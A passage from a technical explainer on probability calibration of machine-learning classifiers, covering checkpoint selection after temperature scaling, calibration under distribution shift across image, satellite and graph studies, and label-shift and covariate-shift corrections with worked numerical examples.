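The raw loss is lowest at epoch 60. Perfect recalibration would reduce it from 0.24 to 0.21 at epoch 60, and from 0.25 to 0.19 at epoch 80. Stopping at epoch 60 therefore avoids some miscalibration that a calibrator could easily have removed, but leaves the loss after perfect recalibration 0.02 higher than it would be at epoch 80.

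Image networks tend to follow this pattern because they become overconfident while they are still getting better at telling the classes apart. But when Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with varying amounts of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), they found that refinement error could reach its minimum before calibration error did if only a few inputs were informative. Selecting on refinement error lowered the final loss whichever minimum came first, by 2% in one example and by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

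### How much it helped in experiments

Berta and colleagues trained two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed digits). They held back a tenth of the training images for validation, picked the best of 300 epochs by each of four criteria, and applied temperature scaling to every selected model. The table gives the average log loss on test data.

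| Network and data | Chosen on raw log loss | Raw Brier score | Accuracy | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
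| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, selecting after temperature scaling lowered the loss by about 3% for both networks, well outside the margins of error, and reduced ECE from about 0.02 to 0.016. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell by about 4% for the ResNet-18 and 2% for the WideResNet, and accuracy rose by about half a point. There was almost no difference on SVHN. Berta and colleagues suggest the raw Brier score for developers who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch, since it is less sensitive to overconfidence than log loss. This worked on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but did not help on CIFAR-100.

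They also tested the method on 196 tabular data sets with two kinds of neural network and with XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, selecting on temperature-scaled loss lowered the final log loss in most cases and often gave better accuracy and AUROC than selecting on raw log loss. Selecting on accuracy often led to a poor log loss, even after temperature scaling.

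### Selecting a checkpoint on temperature-scaled loss

The procedure adds two short steps (3 and 4) to ordinary checkpoint selection.

1. Train for one more epoch and save the checkpoint.
2. Run the network on the validation set and store its logits.
3. Find the temperature that gives these logits the lowest log loss.
4. Record the log loss at that temperature.
5. After the last epoch, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss, together with its temperature.

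The same score can be used to compare network sizes or training settings. Developers already run the network on the validation set to monitor training, so they only need to add the search for the temperature. Berta and colleagues do this in 30 steps of bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the best value. Over 300 epochs, that is 9,000 evaluations of the loss, none of which needs another pass through the network.

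Comparing candidates after calibration can require much more training. In the tabular experiments, selecting by raw log loss gave the earliest epochs on average, and selecting by temperature-scaled loss gave later ones. A developer who stops training when the temperature-scaled loss stops improving will therefore usually train for longer. The satellite networks are an extreme case, with 50 epochs instead of two.

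The procedure uses the same validation examples to fit the temperature and to score the result, so the recorded loss is slightly too low. A standard approximation gives an error of about 1/n per fitted parameter, where n is the number of examples. With one temperature and 5,000 examples, the error is about 0.0002, far less than the differences on CIFAR-100. It is also about the same for every checkpoint, so it barely affects the ranking. Matrix scaling with ten classes has 110 parameters, so the error would be about 0.02, larger than any of the gains on CIFAR-10. A flexible calibrator therefore needs separate data for scoring, or cross-validation.

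Berta and colleagues checked this by fitting the temperature on four fifths of the validation data and scoring it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. This worked no better than fitting and scoring on all the data. With either method, the chosen checkpoint's validation loss is still biased low because it was picked as the best of 300, so the developer needs a fresh test set to report the final loss.

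Another reason to average weights before selecting a model is that the scores are noisy. Ranjan and colleagues found that single networks' scores fluctuated widely between epochs, while averaged networks' scores changed smoothly, which makes selecting an epoch that scored well by chance less likely. To reduce the same noise in language models, *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) averages the weights of 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints or combines the checkpoints' answers by vote.

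For an ensemble, the matching procedure is to score the ensemble as a whole. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* compares tuning the whole ensemble with tuning each member separately, on image, graph, tabular and text data. Joint tuning generally did as well or better, most clearly for the stopping epoch and the temperature. It requires some validation examples that no member has trained on, which leaves less data for training. The paper's compromise is to give the members partly overlapping validation sets.

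### Training methods that look calibrated

Some training methods limit a network's confidence. Label smoothing, for example, might set the target for the labelled class to 0.9 instead of 1 and share the remaining 0.1 among all the classes. Networks trained this way can look very good compared with an ordinary network that hasn't been calibrated yet.

The advantage may disappear after post-hoc correction. Berta and colleagues summarise *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) as finding that changing the training loss can improve calibration before such a correction, but not after it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports something similar for artificially damaged ImageNet photographs. Label smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but the paper recommends training without it and fitting a temperature afterwards.

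The two parts of the loss suggest why. Suppose an ordinary network has a calibration error of 0.06 and a refinement error of 0.24, and a smoothed one has 0.01 and 0.26. The smoothed network has the lower raw loss, 0.27 against 0.30, but the higher loss after a perfect correction, 0.26 against 0.24. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that real methods also lower calibration error at the expense of refinement. Most methods it tested for improving confidence estimates, including popular calibration methods, made misclassified inputs harder to detect. Rescaling with a single temperature can do little to reverse that.

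Chidambaram and Ge, however, cite several studies in which data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) or a regularised loss did better than temperature scaling alone. A developer can combine either method with temperature scaling, so the useful comparison is between networks trained with and without these methods, after fitting a temperature to each. If the augmented or regularised network still has the lower loss, it is the better candidate.

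Theory suggests that calibration needn't constrain the choice of regularisation strength. In a simplified mathematical setting, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) compares regularisation tuned for the lowest loss with regularisation tuned for the lowest error. After temperature scaling, the resulting models had very similar calibration.

### When the order hardly matters

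Temperature scaling can't change a ranking of two-class models by AUROC, or of single networks by accuracy. In other cases, the order matters mainly when networks overfit. Ranjan and colleagues expect little difference when the labels are nearly clean, when regularisation is strong, or when there is so much data that no example recurs often enough in training for the network to memorise it. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, their ensembles had a test error of 8.30% after naive selection and 8.24% after post-hoc selection. On five prediction tasks from US census data, the ensembles' losses under the two methods differed by at most 0.005.

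Post-hoc selection can also do slightly worse. On one collection of Reddit discussions, it raised the ensemble's error from 50.3% to 51.3%. This may be partly because Ranjan and colleagues stopped all the members at the same epoch for post-hoc selection, but let each member stop at its own epoch for naive selection.

Small validation sets are a more common obstacle. In the tabular experiments by Berta and colleagues, the advantage of temperature-scaled loss became visible only with about 1,600 validation examples. Below that, the results were too noisy to show which order was better.

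## What happens to calibration when the data change?

A change in the mix of inputs can make a model lose its calibration, even if its accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to both sharp and blurred photographs, and is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones. If two thirds of the original photographs are sharp, 80% of its answers are right, so it is calibrated. If only one third of the new photographs are sharp, 70% of its answers are right, and its confidence is ten percentage points too high.

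This is covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs has changed. A model that gave the sharp photographs 0.9 and the blurred ones 0.6 would have stayed calibrated. But calibration only requires each confidence level to match the average accuracy at that level, and a calibrator fits this match to the mix in its calibration set. Label shift and conditional shift are worse because they can miscalibrate even a model that gives every source input its true probability.

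### The benchmarks of 2019 and 2021

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, and methods that improved calibration on the original data didn't necessarily improve it on the shifted data. Traditional post-hoc calibration fell short under shift, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

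Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared architectures instead of correction methods. It covered 180 image classifiers from 16 families and 79 test sets. Seventy-five of these were versions of ImageNet-C, ImageNet photographs artificially damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, pixelation or compression, at five severities each. The other four were the original photographs and three natural variations: ImageNet-V2 (a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected), ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and sculptures of the same objects) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an older network, ResNet-50, got them wrong). The researchers fitted one temperature per model on 10,000 undamaged photographs and never refitted it.

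Calibration error generally rose with the severity of the damage, as in 2019. But it rose more slowly for two designs new at the time, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, both before and after temperature scaling. For some model families it rose so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photographs but better calibrated on badly damaged ones.

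The paper's fairly optimistic conclusion was that good calibration on source data seemed likely to carry over, because models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on the natural variations. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, since a better architecture can stay ahead under shift even if a better calibrator for the same network doesn't.

### Newer networks whose ECE fell

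Hekler and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the six ImageNet networks described earlier, three older (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three newer (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). They fitted all the calibrators on undamaged photographs, and tested them on 95 damaged versions of ImageNet (19 kinds of damage, each at five severities), ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

As expected, the older networks' ECE rose with each step in severity. The newer networks also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

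Calibrating the newer networks first could remove this apparent advantage. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no calibration. Ensemble temperature scaling, isotonic regression and splines also worsened calibration at those severities. The flexible methods lost much of their lead over temperature scaling as severity increased, and they did worse than it on the Vision Transformer at the highest severity. One would expect this if part of what a flexible curve learns is specific to the source data.

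### How two errors can cancel

The newer networks were underconfident on clean photographs, and a shift in the data usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. The invented figures below, in percentage points, show how the two errors can cancel.

| Data | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Raw error | Confidence after recalibration | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 86 | 77 | 9 too low | 86 | 0 |
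| Target | 66 | 65 | 1 too low | 74 | 8 too high |

The shift reduces accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only 12. The raw model's confidence started nine points below its accuracy, so it ends up only about one point below. The recalibrated model's confidence started level with its accuracy, so it ends up eight points overconfident.

The example also shows when recalibration starts to do harm. Let u be the raw model's underconfidence on source data (9 here) and d the extra fall in accuracy compared with confidence (20 − 12 = 8). If the shift lowers raw and recalibrated confidence equally, then on target data

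raw error = |d − u|

error after recalibration = d

so recalibration does harm once d exceeds u/2, which is 4.5 points here. If d were only 3, the raw model would be six points off and the recalibrated one three. This is only a rough guide, because ECE can be larger than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

On ImageNet-V2, post-hoc calibration clearly helped ConvNeXt and hurt EVA, although Hekler and colleagues, in one summary of the natural shifts, describe the newer networks as having a higher ECE after calibration than before it. ConvNeXt's ECE on clean photographs was 0.094, nearly all of it from underconfidence, so u was about 9.4 points. If its ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2, as the range for the newer networks implies, then d was below u/2 and, by the rule, recalibration should still have helped. EVA may have started with less underconfidence, or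 its confidence may have fallen less.

The result on ImageNet-A is harder to explain this way. Calibration raised ConvNeXt's ECE, which suggests that the model was no longer underconfident, yet Hekler and colleagues describe it as underconfident even under severe natural shifts. Both statements could be true only if its confidence was too high for some groups of predictions and too low for others.

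*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had already described this kind of cancellation in 2021. One model family it tested, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean photographs, and its raw ECE fell as the damage increased. The paper argues that the confidence of such networks happens to suit a high level of shift, and that they aren't better calibrated in general. After temperature scaling, the family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families. Label smoothing may have caused the underconfidence. In a separate experiment, the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest raw ECE depended on the severity of the damage, so a developer would have to know the shift in advance to choose it.

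Cancellation doesn't fully explain the newer networks' advantage. Hekler and colleagues found that removing these networks' initial underconfidence also removed the surprising fall in ECE. But after calibration, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift.

### Satellite images through clouds

Satellite images give a clearer example of a case where a temperature fitted on source data does almost nothing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept every encoder frozen and trained a small linear classifier on its output for each of four data sets. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per data set, then added artificial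 clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Average ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and from 0.038 to 0.241 for the ordinary ones. Temperature scaling had improved calibration on clean images, but it did not help on cloudy ones because the temperatures contained no information about clouds. With scaling, the two groups' ECEs were 0.403 and 0.251.

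Swin-Tiny looks like another case of cancellation. It had the highest ECE of any encoder on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at the third level of cloud (about 0.09). Temperature scaling lowered its ECE slightly under the lightest cloud but raised it by 0.069 at the third level and 0.083 at the fifth, more than for any other encoder. This would make sense if Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images.

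At the highest cloud severity, temperature scaling raised ECE by about 0.01 on average over the 16 encoders but lowered log loss by about 0.31. Nearly all of the drop in log loss came from one encoder, Prithvi, where it fell by 4.94. Without Prithvi, the average change in log loss is less than 0.01. Log loss fell for eight encoders and rose for the other eight.

The difference comes from how log loss treats extreme mistakes. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 and the wrong one 0.9999. The log loss is 9.2. A temperature of 2 raises the true class to about 0.01 and lowers the wrong one to about 0.99. The log loss halves to 4.6, but the confidence is still 0.99 in a wrong answer. Prithvi's result is similar, since its ECE fell only from about 0.70 to 0.64. Making wild errors less wild is useful, and a proper loss should reward it. But the average in this case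 says little about whether a temperature fitted on clean data helps a typical encoder under heavy cloud. (The Brier score mostly agreed with ECE.)

Lehmann and colleagues also investigated why confidence fell too little. They measured how similar each encoder's internal representations of clean and damaged images were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the ordinary ones 0.61. If an encoder's output hardly changes when clouds cover the scene, the confidence of the classifier on top is unlikely to fall much. Encoders whose representations changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE, but the correlation was statistically significant for only six of the 15 combinations of damage and severity. The representations of one satellite encoder, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was among the least overconfident. The satellite and ordinary encoders also differ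 in architecture and size, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Graph networks can err in both directions

Distribution shift usually makes image classifiers more overconfident. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, by Bahi (2026), shows that this pattern doesn't hold in general. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. Neighbours are informative when links mostly join nodes of the same class. The share of links that join nodes of the same class is the graph's homophily, h.

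Bahi analyses a simplified two-class case in which a linear network averages the features of each node's neighbours. If the network is calibrated on the source graph and gives an answer with log odds t, then

confidence = σ(t), accuracy = σ(κt), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The number κ depends on the homophily of the source graph, hₛ, that of the target graph, hₜ, and the strength of the features' signal relative to their noise, ρ:

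κ = (2hₜ − 1)(1 + 4hₛ(1 − hₛ)ρ) / [(2hₛ − 1)(1 + 4hₜ(1 − hₜ)ρ)]

The network is calibrated if κ is 1, overconfident if κ is lower and underconfident if κ is higher. If κ is positive, dividing the log odds by a temperature of 1/κ corrects the miscalibration exactly.

When hₛ = 0.8 and ρ = 1, a temperature fitted on the source graph would be 1. If homophily falls to 0.65 on the target graph, κ is 0.43, and answers given with 0.9 confidence are right only 72% of the time. The correct temperature would be 2.3. If homophily rises to 0.9 instead, κ is 1.61, and answers given with that confidence are right 97% of the time, because neighbours are more reliable than they were on the source graph. The correct temperature is then 0.62.

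Adding noise to the target features, by contrast, always lowers κ in this model. Bahi calls this covariate shift, but in the terms used here it is partly conditional shift, because the noise also changes the chance of each class given the features. In simulations, the predicted temperatures closely matched the best ones (correlation 0.99).

On five real graphs with added feature noise, the temperature fitted on source data did better than the theory might suggest. The last column shows the ECE when the temperature is fitted using target labels, which developers usually don't have.

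| Graph | Homophily | ECE without calibration | With source temperature | With target temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The source temperature lowered ECE on four graphs and raised it on one. On most of those four, a better temperature could have removed a good deal more error. Bahi's claim that source-fitted calibrators fail under shift seems too strong for these results.

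The exception, roman-empire, fits the pattern seen in EVA. Its average confidence started seven points below its accuracy and ended 57 points above it as Bahi increased the noise. On minesweeper, where the source temperature helped, confidence started seven points too high. When a network is overconfident on source data, the fitted temperature lowers its confidence, which is also the correction needed after most shifts. The temperature fitted to an underconfident network raises its confidence and so worsens any overconfidence after the shift.

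### When people disagree about the label

What counts as a correct probability can change even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose 60 of 100 people think that one sentence follows from another. A data set that keeps only the majority answer labels the pair "yes", and training on such labels pushes a model toward giving "yes" nearly all the probability. But 0.6 is the better answer if a user wants to know how people would judge the pair.

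In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the full distribution of human answers, for each of nine combinations of model and data set. Dogah then compared their Brier scores against human answers on held-out examples. For small photographs from CIFAR-10, with about 51 judgements each, the temperature fitted to majority labels gave a Brier score that was worse by only 0.002 to 0.003. For pairs of sentences with 100 judgements each, the score was worse by 0.045 to 0.134. Isotonic regression showed gaps of similar size, so the problem isn't specific to temperature scaling.

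The image result is simple to interpret because people rarely disagree about what these photographs show. The language result probably mixes two effects, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different kinds of input as well as different kinds of label. It fitted the majority-label temperature on an ordinary validation set and the other on examples from the test collection, which contains unusually ambiguous sentences.

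The ECE figures, which compare the models with majority labels, suggest that the inputs matter a lot. If only the kind of label mattered, we would expect the temperature fitted on majority labels to give the lower ECE. It did so in only one of the six language cases, the smallest model on one of the two sentence collections (0.091 against 0.130). On the other collection, the same model's ECE was 0.241 with the temperature from majority labels and 0.041 with the one from human distributions. Fitting both temperatures on the same ambiguous sentences would separate the effect of the labels from that of the inputs. The models are also small and old by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters, and half of the language results come from models that were right only 50 to 53% of the time.

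### Where the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is over whether calibration on source data predicts calibration on target data. In 2021 it seemed to for ImageNet models. But when Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the third level of cloud, the two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones).

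Much of this may come from which models each study compared. The 2021 study included families with large differences in accuracy and calibration, and looked at both measures together. The satellite encoders' ECEs on clean images all lay between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so part of the encoders' order on clean images was probably noise. Their order at the third level of cloud did agree fairly well with their order at the fifth (τ = 0.72), where the differences in ECE were much larger.

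The newer ImageNet results also don't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of their architectures on photographs of skin lesions, then applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners. ECE rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet comes from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from the architecture. The satellite study makes this less convincing, because pretraining on satellite images gave no protection and was associated with greater overconfidence.

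A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on a few thousand skin photographs may have removed the networks' initial underconfidence, leaving nothing to offset the effect of the damage. Comparing average confidence with accuracy on the undamaged skin photographs would test this.

Artificial and natural shifts are difficult to place on one scale. Artificial damage can be far more severe than a sensible developer would tolerate. At the highest level of sensor noise, the satellite classifiers were right only 8% of the time, so ECE mostly reflects how confident they still were. ImageNet-V2 is much milder, because its creators tried to reproduce the original data. ImageNet-A was selected for the errors of one network, a ResNet-50, so it is especially hard for that network and probably for similar ones, however robust they are in general. This makes it an uneven test of older designs against newer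 ones, and Hekler and colleagues include a ResNet-50 among the older ones.

Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident on source data explains more of the results than the kind of shift does. ResNet and the Vision Transformer, both older designs, still benefited from source-fitted calibration on ImageNet-V2 and, to a lesser extent, on ImageNet-A. So did the network on the minesweeper graph, which started overconfident. The clearest harm was to EVA and to the network on roman-empire, which both started underconfident. A developer can check this before deployment from the fitted temperature. If it is below 1, calibration will raise the model's confidence, and a shift that lowers accuracy more than confidence could leave the calibrated model worse calibrated than the raw one.

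## Can calibration be restored on new data?

A developer who has labels for the target data can fit a new calibrator to them. Without labels, no method can guarantee calibration on the target data unless it assumes something about how the data have changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a small example.

Suppose two target data sets contain only copies of the same input, so the model gives every case the same score. A quarter of the cases are positive in one data set and three quarters in the other. A method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs has the same information for both data sets, so it outputs the same probability q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| on one data set and |q − 3/4| on the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. An output of 0.5 minimizes the larger error,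 but is still off by 25 percentage points on both data sets.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets, which list several classes and are meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. If a method's sets must include the true class with 90% probability on every possible target, then in the worst case they contain at least 90% of the classes on average, or at least 900 when there are 1,000 classes.

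Every method for restoring calibration without target labels therefore relies on an assumption about the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating that assumption before choosing a method. If developers have verified the type of shift, such as covariate shift or label shift, a method without labels may be justified. Otherwise, they need a labelled sample from the target distribution.

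### Reweighting the source examples

Under covariate shift, labelled source examples still show how often each kind of input has each label. Only the proportions of the inputs are wrong. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each source example w(x) times, where

w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

and pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) are the frequencies of the input x in the source and the target. For any loss ℓ, such as the log loss of a calibrator's output,

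average target loss = Σₓ pₜ(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) ℓ(x, y) = Σₓ pₛ(x) w(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

The last expression is the weighted average loss on the source. The step works because p(y | x) is the same in both data sets. With exact weights and enough data, the calibrator with the lowest weighted loss on the source also has the lowest loss on the target.

The earlier classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8. Sharp photographs make up two thirds of the source but only one third of the target, so each sharp one gets a weight of 1/2 and each blurred one a weight of 2. In a calibration set of 200 sharp and 100 blurred photographs, the classifier is right on 180 of the sharp ones and 60 of the blurred ones. The weighted number of right answers is 90 + 120 = 210 out of a weighted total of 300, so the calibrator replaces 0.8 with 0.7, which is correct for the target.

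Weighting matters here because blurred photographs can't be identified from their scores. If accuracy depended only on the score, a flexible enough calibrator could learn the right correction without weights. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, Platt scaling under a mild covariate shift had a Brier score of 0.232 without weights and 0.231 with them. They also built a case in which predictions with low scores were right more often than those with high scores, a pattern that their rising Platt curves couldn't fit. Weighting lowered the Brier score there from 0.324 to 0.256.

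In practice, nobody knows how frequent a particular photograph is. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no class labels. If c(x) is its probability that x comes from the target, and ρ is the share of target inputs in its training data, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = [(1 − ρ) / ρ] · [c(x) / (1 − c(x))]

With equal numbers of source and target photographs, a blurred one has c = 2/3 and a weight of 2, and a sharp one has c = 1/3 and a weight of 1/2, as before. This second classifier has to be well calibrated too, because a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.999 gives 999.

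*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applied such weights to Platt scaling and temperature scaling. *IW-GAE* (2023) compared importance weighting with two calibrators designed for shifted data but which do not use target inputs. Those two were competitive on some pairs of image collections but did worse on average, so target information seems worth using when it is available.

### When source and target hardly overlap

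Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all weights are equal, the effective size is the number of examples. The 300 photographs above have an effective size of 300² / (200 × 0.25 + 100 × 4) = 200. If 990 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90, the effective size is about 12, and a calibrator fitted to these examples depends almost entirely on the labels of those ten.

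*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) names large weights as a cause of poor performance. A weight is large when an input is common in the target and rare in the source. If a kind of input never occurs in the source, no weight can help, because there is no labelled example to weight. Developers often cap the largest weights, which makes the fit more stable but corrects the proportions only partly.

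The effective sample size can also look excellent when the method has failed completely. Afrin and Shihab moved calibrators between language tasks, such as solving maths problems, summarising conversations and writing code, and estimated the weights from the words in the questions. For the median transfer, the source–target classifier separated the two tasks perfectly (AUROC 1.0), yet the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The weights were nearly equal because every source question looked about equally unlike the target and the researchers had capped and rescaled the weights.

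Weighted Platt scaling therefore had the same average Brier score as the unweighted version, 0.362. This doesn't show that p(y | x) had changed between tasks, because the source and target data lacked the overlap the method needs. Another way of representing the questions might have revealed some overlap. A developer should check both the effective sample size and how well the source–target classifier separates the data.

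### Correcting for a new mix of classes

Under label shift, the correction applies to the classes instead of the inputs. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) p(y). Since p(x | y) is the same in both data sets, changing from source to target only replaces pₛ(y) with pₜ(y):

pₜ(y | x) = pₛ(y | x) w(y) / Σₖ pₛ(k | x) w(k), with w(y) = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)

The earlier patient had a 0.8 chance of illness when half of all patients were ill. If only 10% of the target patients are ill, the weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for ill and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for healthy. The products are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36, so the corrected probability of illness is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. It is lower because the same symptoms are more likely to have a harmless cause when fewer patients are ill.

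The developer still has to find the new prevalence, which is possible without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for cases of each true class. Say the model flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones on labelled source data. If it flags 27% of the target patients, the prevalence π must satisfy

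0.27 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.1. Taking the 27% at face value would have overstated the prevalence almost threefold. With K classes, the same reasoning gives K linear equations, and the solution is the inverse of the confusion matrix times the vector of predicted frequencies.

Lipton and colleagues show that this works even with an inaccurate or uncalibrated model, as long as the matrix has an inverse. It has none if the model flags ill and healthy patients equally often, and prevalence then can't be estimated. If the two rates are close, the estimates are very noisy. For example, if the model flagged 25% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, an error of one point in the share of flagged patients would shift the estimated prevalence by 20 points, compared with 1.4 points in the example above.

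The other main approach is expectation–maximisation (EM). *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) sets out its two alternating steps. The developer starts with a rough estimate of the target prevalence, uses it to correct every patient's probability, and takes the average corrected probability as the next estimate. For example, suppose a calibrated model gives every patient either 0.8 or 0.2, the source prevalence is 50%, and 26% of the target patients get 0.8. Starting from 50%, the estimate falls to 36%, 27% and 22%, and eventually settles at 10%.

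EM uses the model's probabilities directly, so its results depend on how well they are calibrated. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the model must be fully calibrated on the source for EM to converge to the true prevalence, and weaker kinds of calibration aren't enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proposes calibrating on source data before running EM. The 2026 paper reports that this combination has consistently done better than confusion-matrix methods. Calibrating on source data can therefore be useful even when the resulting probabilities are wrong for the target.

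All this depends on the shift being a label shift. When Afrin and Shihab simulated one, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, about a third of the improvement they got by using the true class frequencies. On the real transfers between tasks, where more than the class frequencies had changed, EM was the only correction that gave a worse average Brier score than no correction.

Some methods replace the assumption about the shift with another source of information. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) learns a correction from the joint predictions of the model and a second, reference model. Bahi's correction for graph networks uses a label-free estimate of accuracy on the target data. By the argument at the start of this section, neither correction can be more dependable than the reference model or estimate it uses.

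### Making the calibration set more varied

Sometimes a developer must calibrate a model before any target data exist. The developer can alter the calibration images at random, for instance by blurring them or adding noise, and fit the temperature to the altered images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real shift. The developer can also collect labelled data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and learn how the best temperature depends on the source. The researchers consider this second approach highly impractical, because the sources would have to cover whatever data the model is later used on.

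A third approach adds unrelated images to the calibration set, such as photographs of fabric and tree bark for a classifier of chest X-rays. The developer labels each added image with equal probability for every class and fits the temperature to the combined set.

Suppose a two-class model gives every input a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of 1,000 calibration images, so it needs no correction. Adding 100 unrelated images, each with a target of 0.5, lowers the best constant confidence to (900 + 50) / 1,100, or about 0.86. The model is now almost four points underconfident on source data. If a shift later reduces its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence, it will be six points overconfident instead of ten. With a single temperature, this method deliberately makes the model underconfident on source data so that it will be less overconfident after such a shift.

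### Temperatures that depend on familiarity

Density-aware calibration varies the margin from input to input. It measures how closely an input's internal representation resembles those of known data, then adjusts the temperature accordingly. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use

T(x) = T · [1 + γ tanh(s · d(x))]

where d(x) is the number of standard deviations by which the input's log density is above the average of the calibration set. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so γ limits the size of the adjustment. With T = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and s = −1, a typical input (d = 0) keeps a temperature of 1.5, while an unfamiliar one (d = −2) gets about 2.2 and a lower confidence.

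The developer fits s on source data, so the method extrapolates the relationship between familiarity and errors from the source to the target. The extrapolation fails if the model is accurate on unfamiliar inputs, or if it makes new kinds of mistakes on inputs that look familiar.

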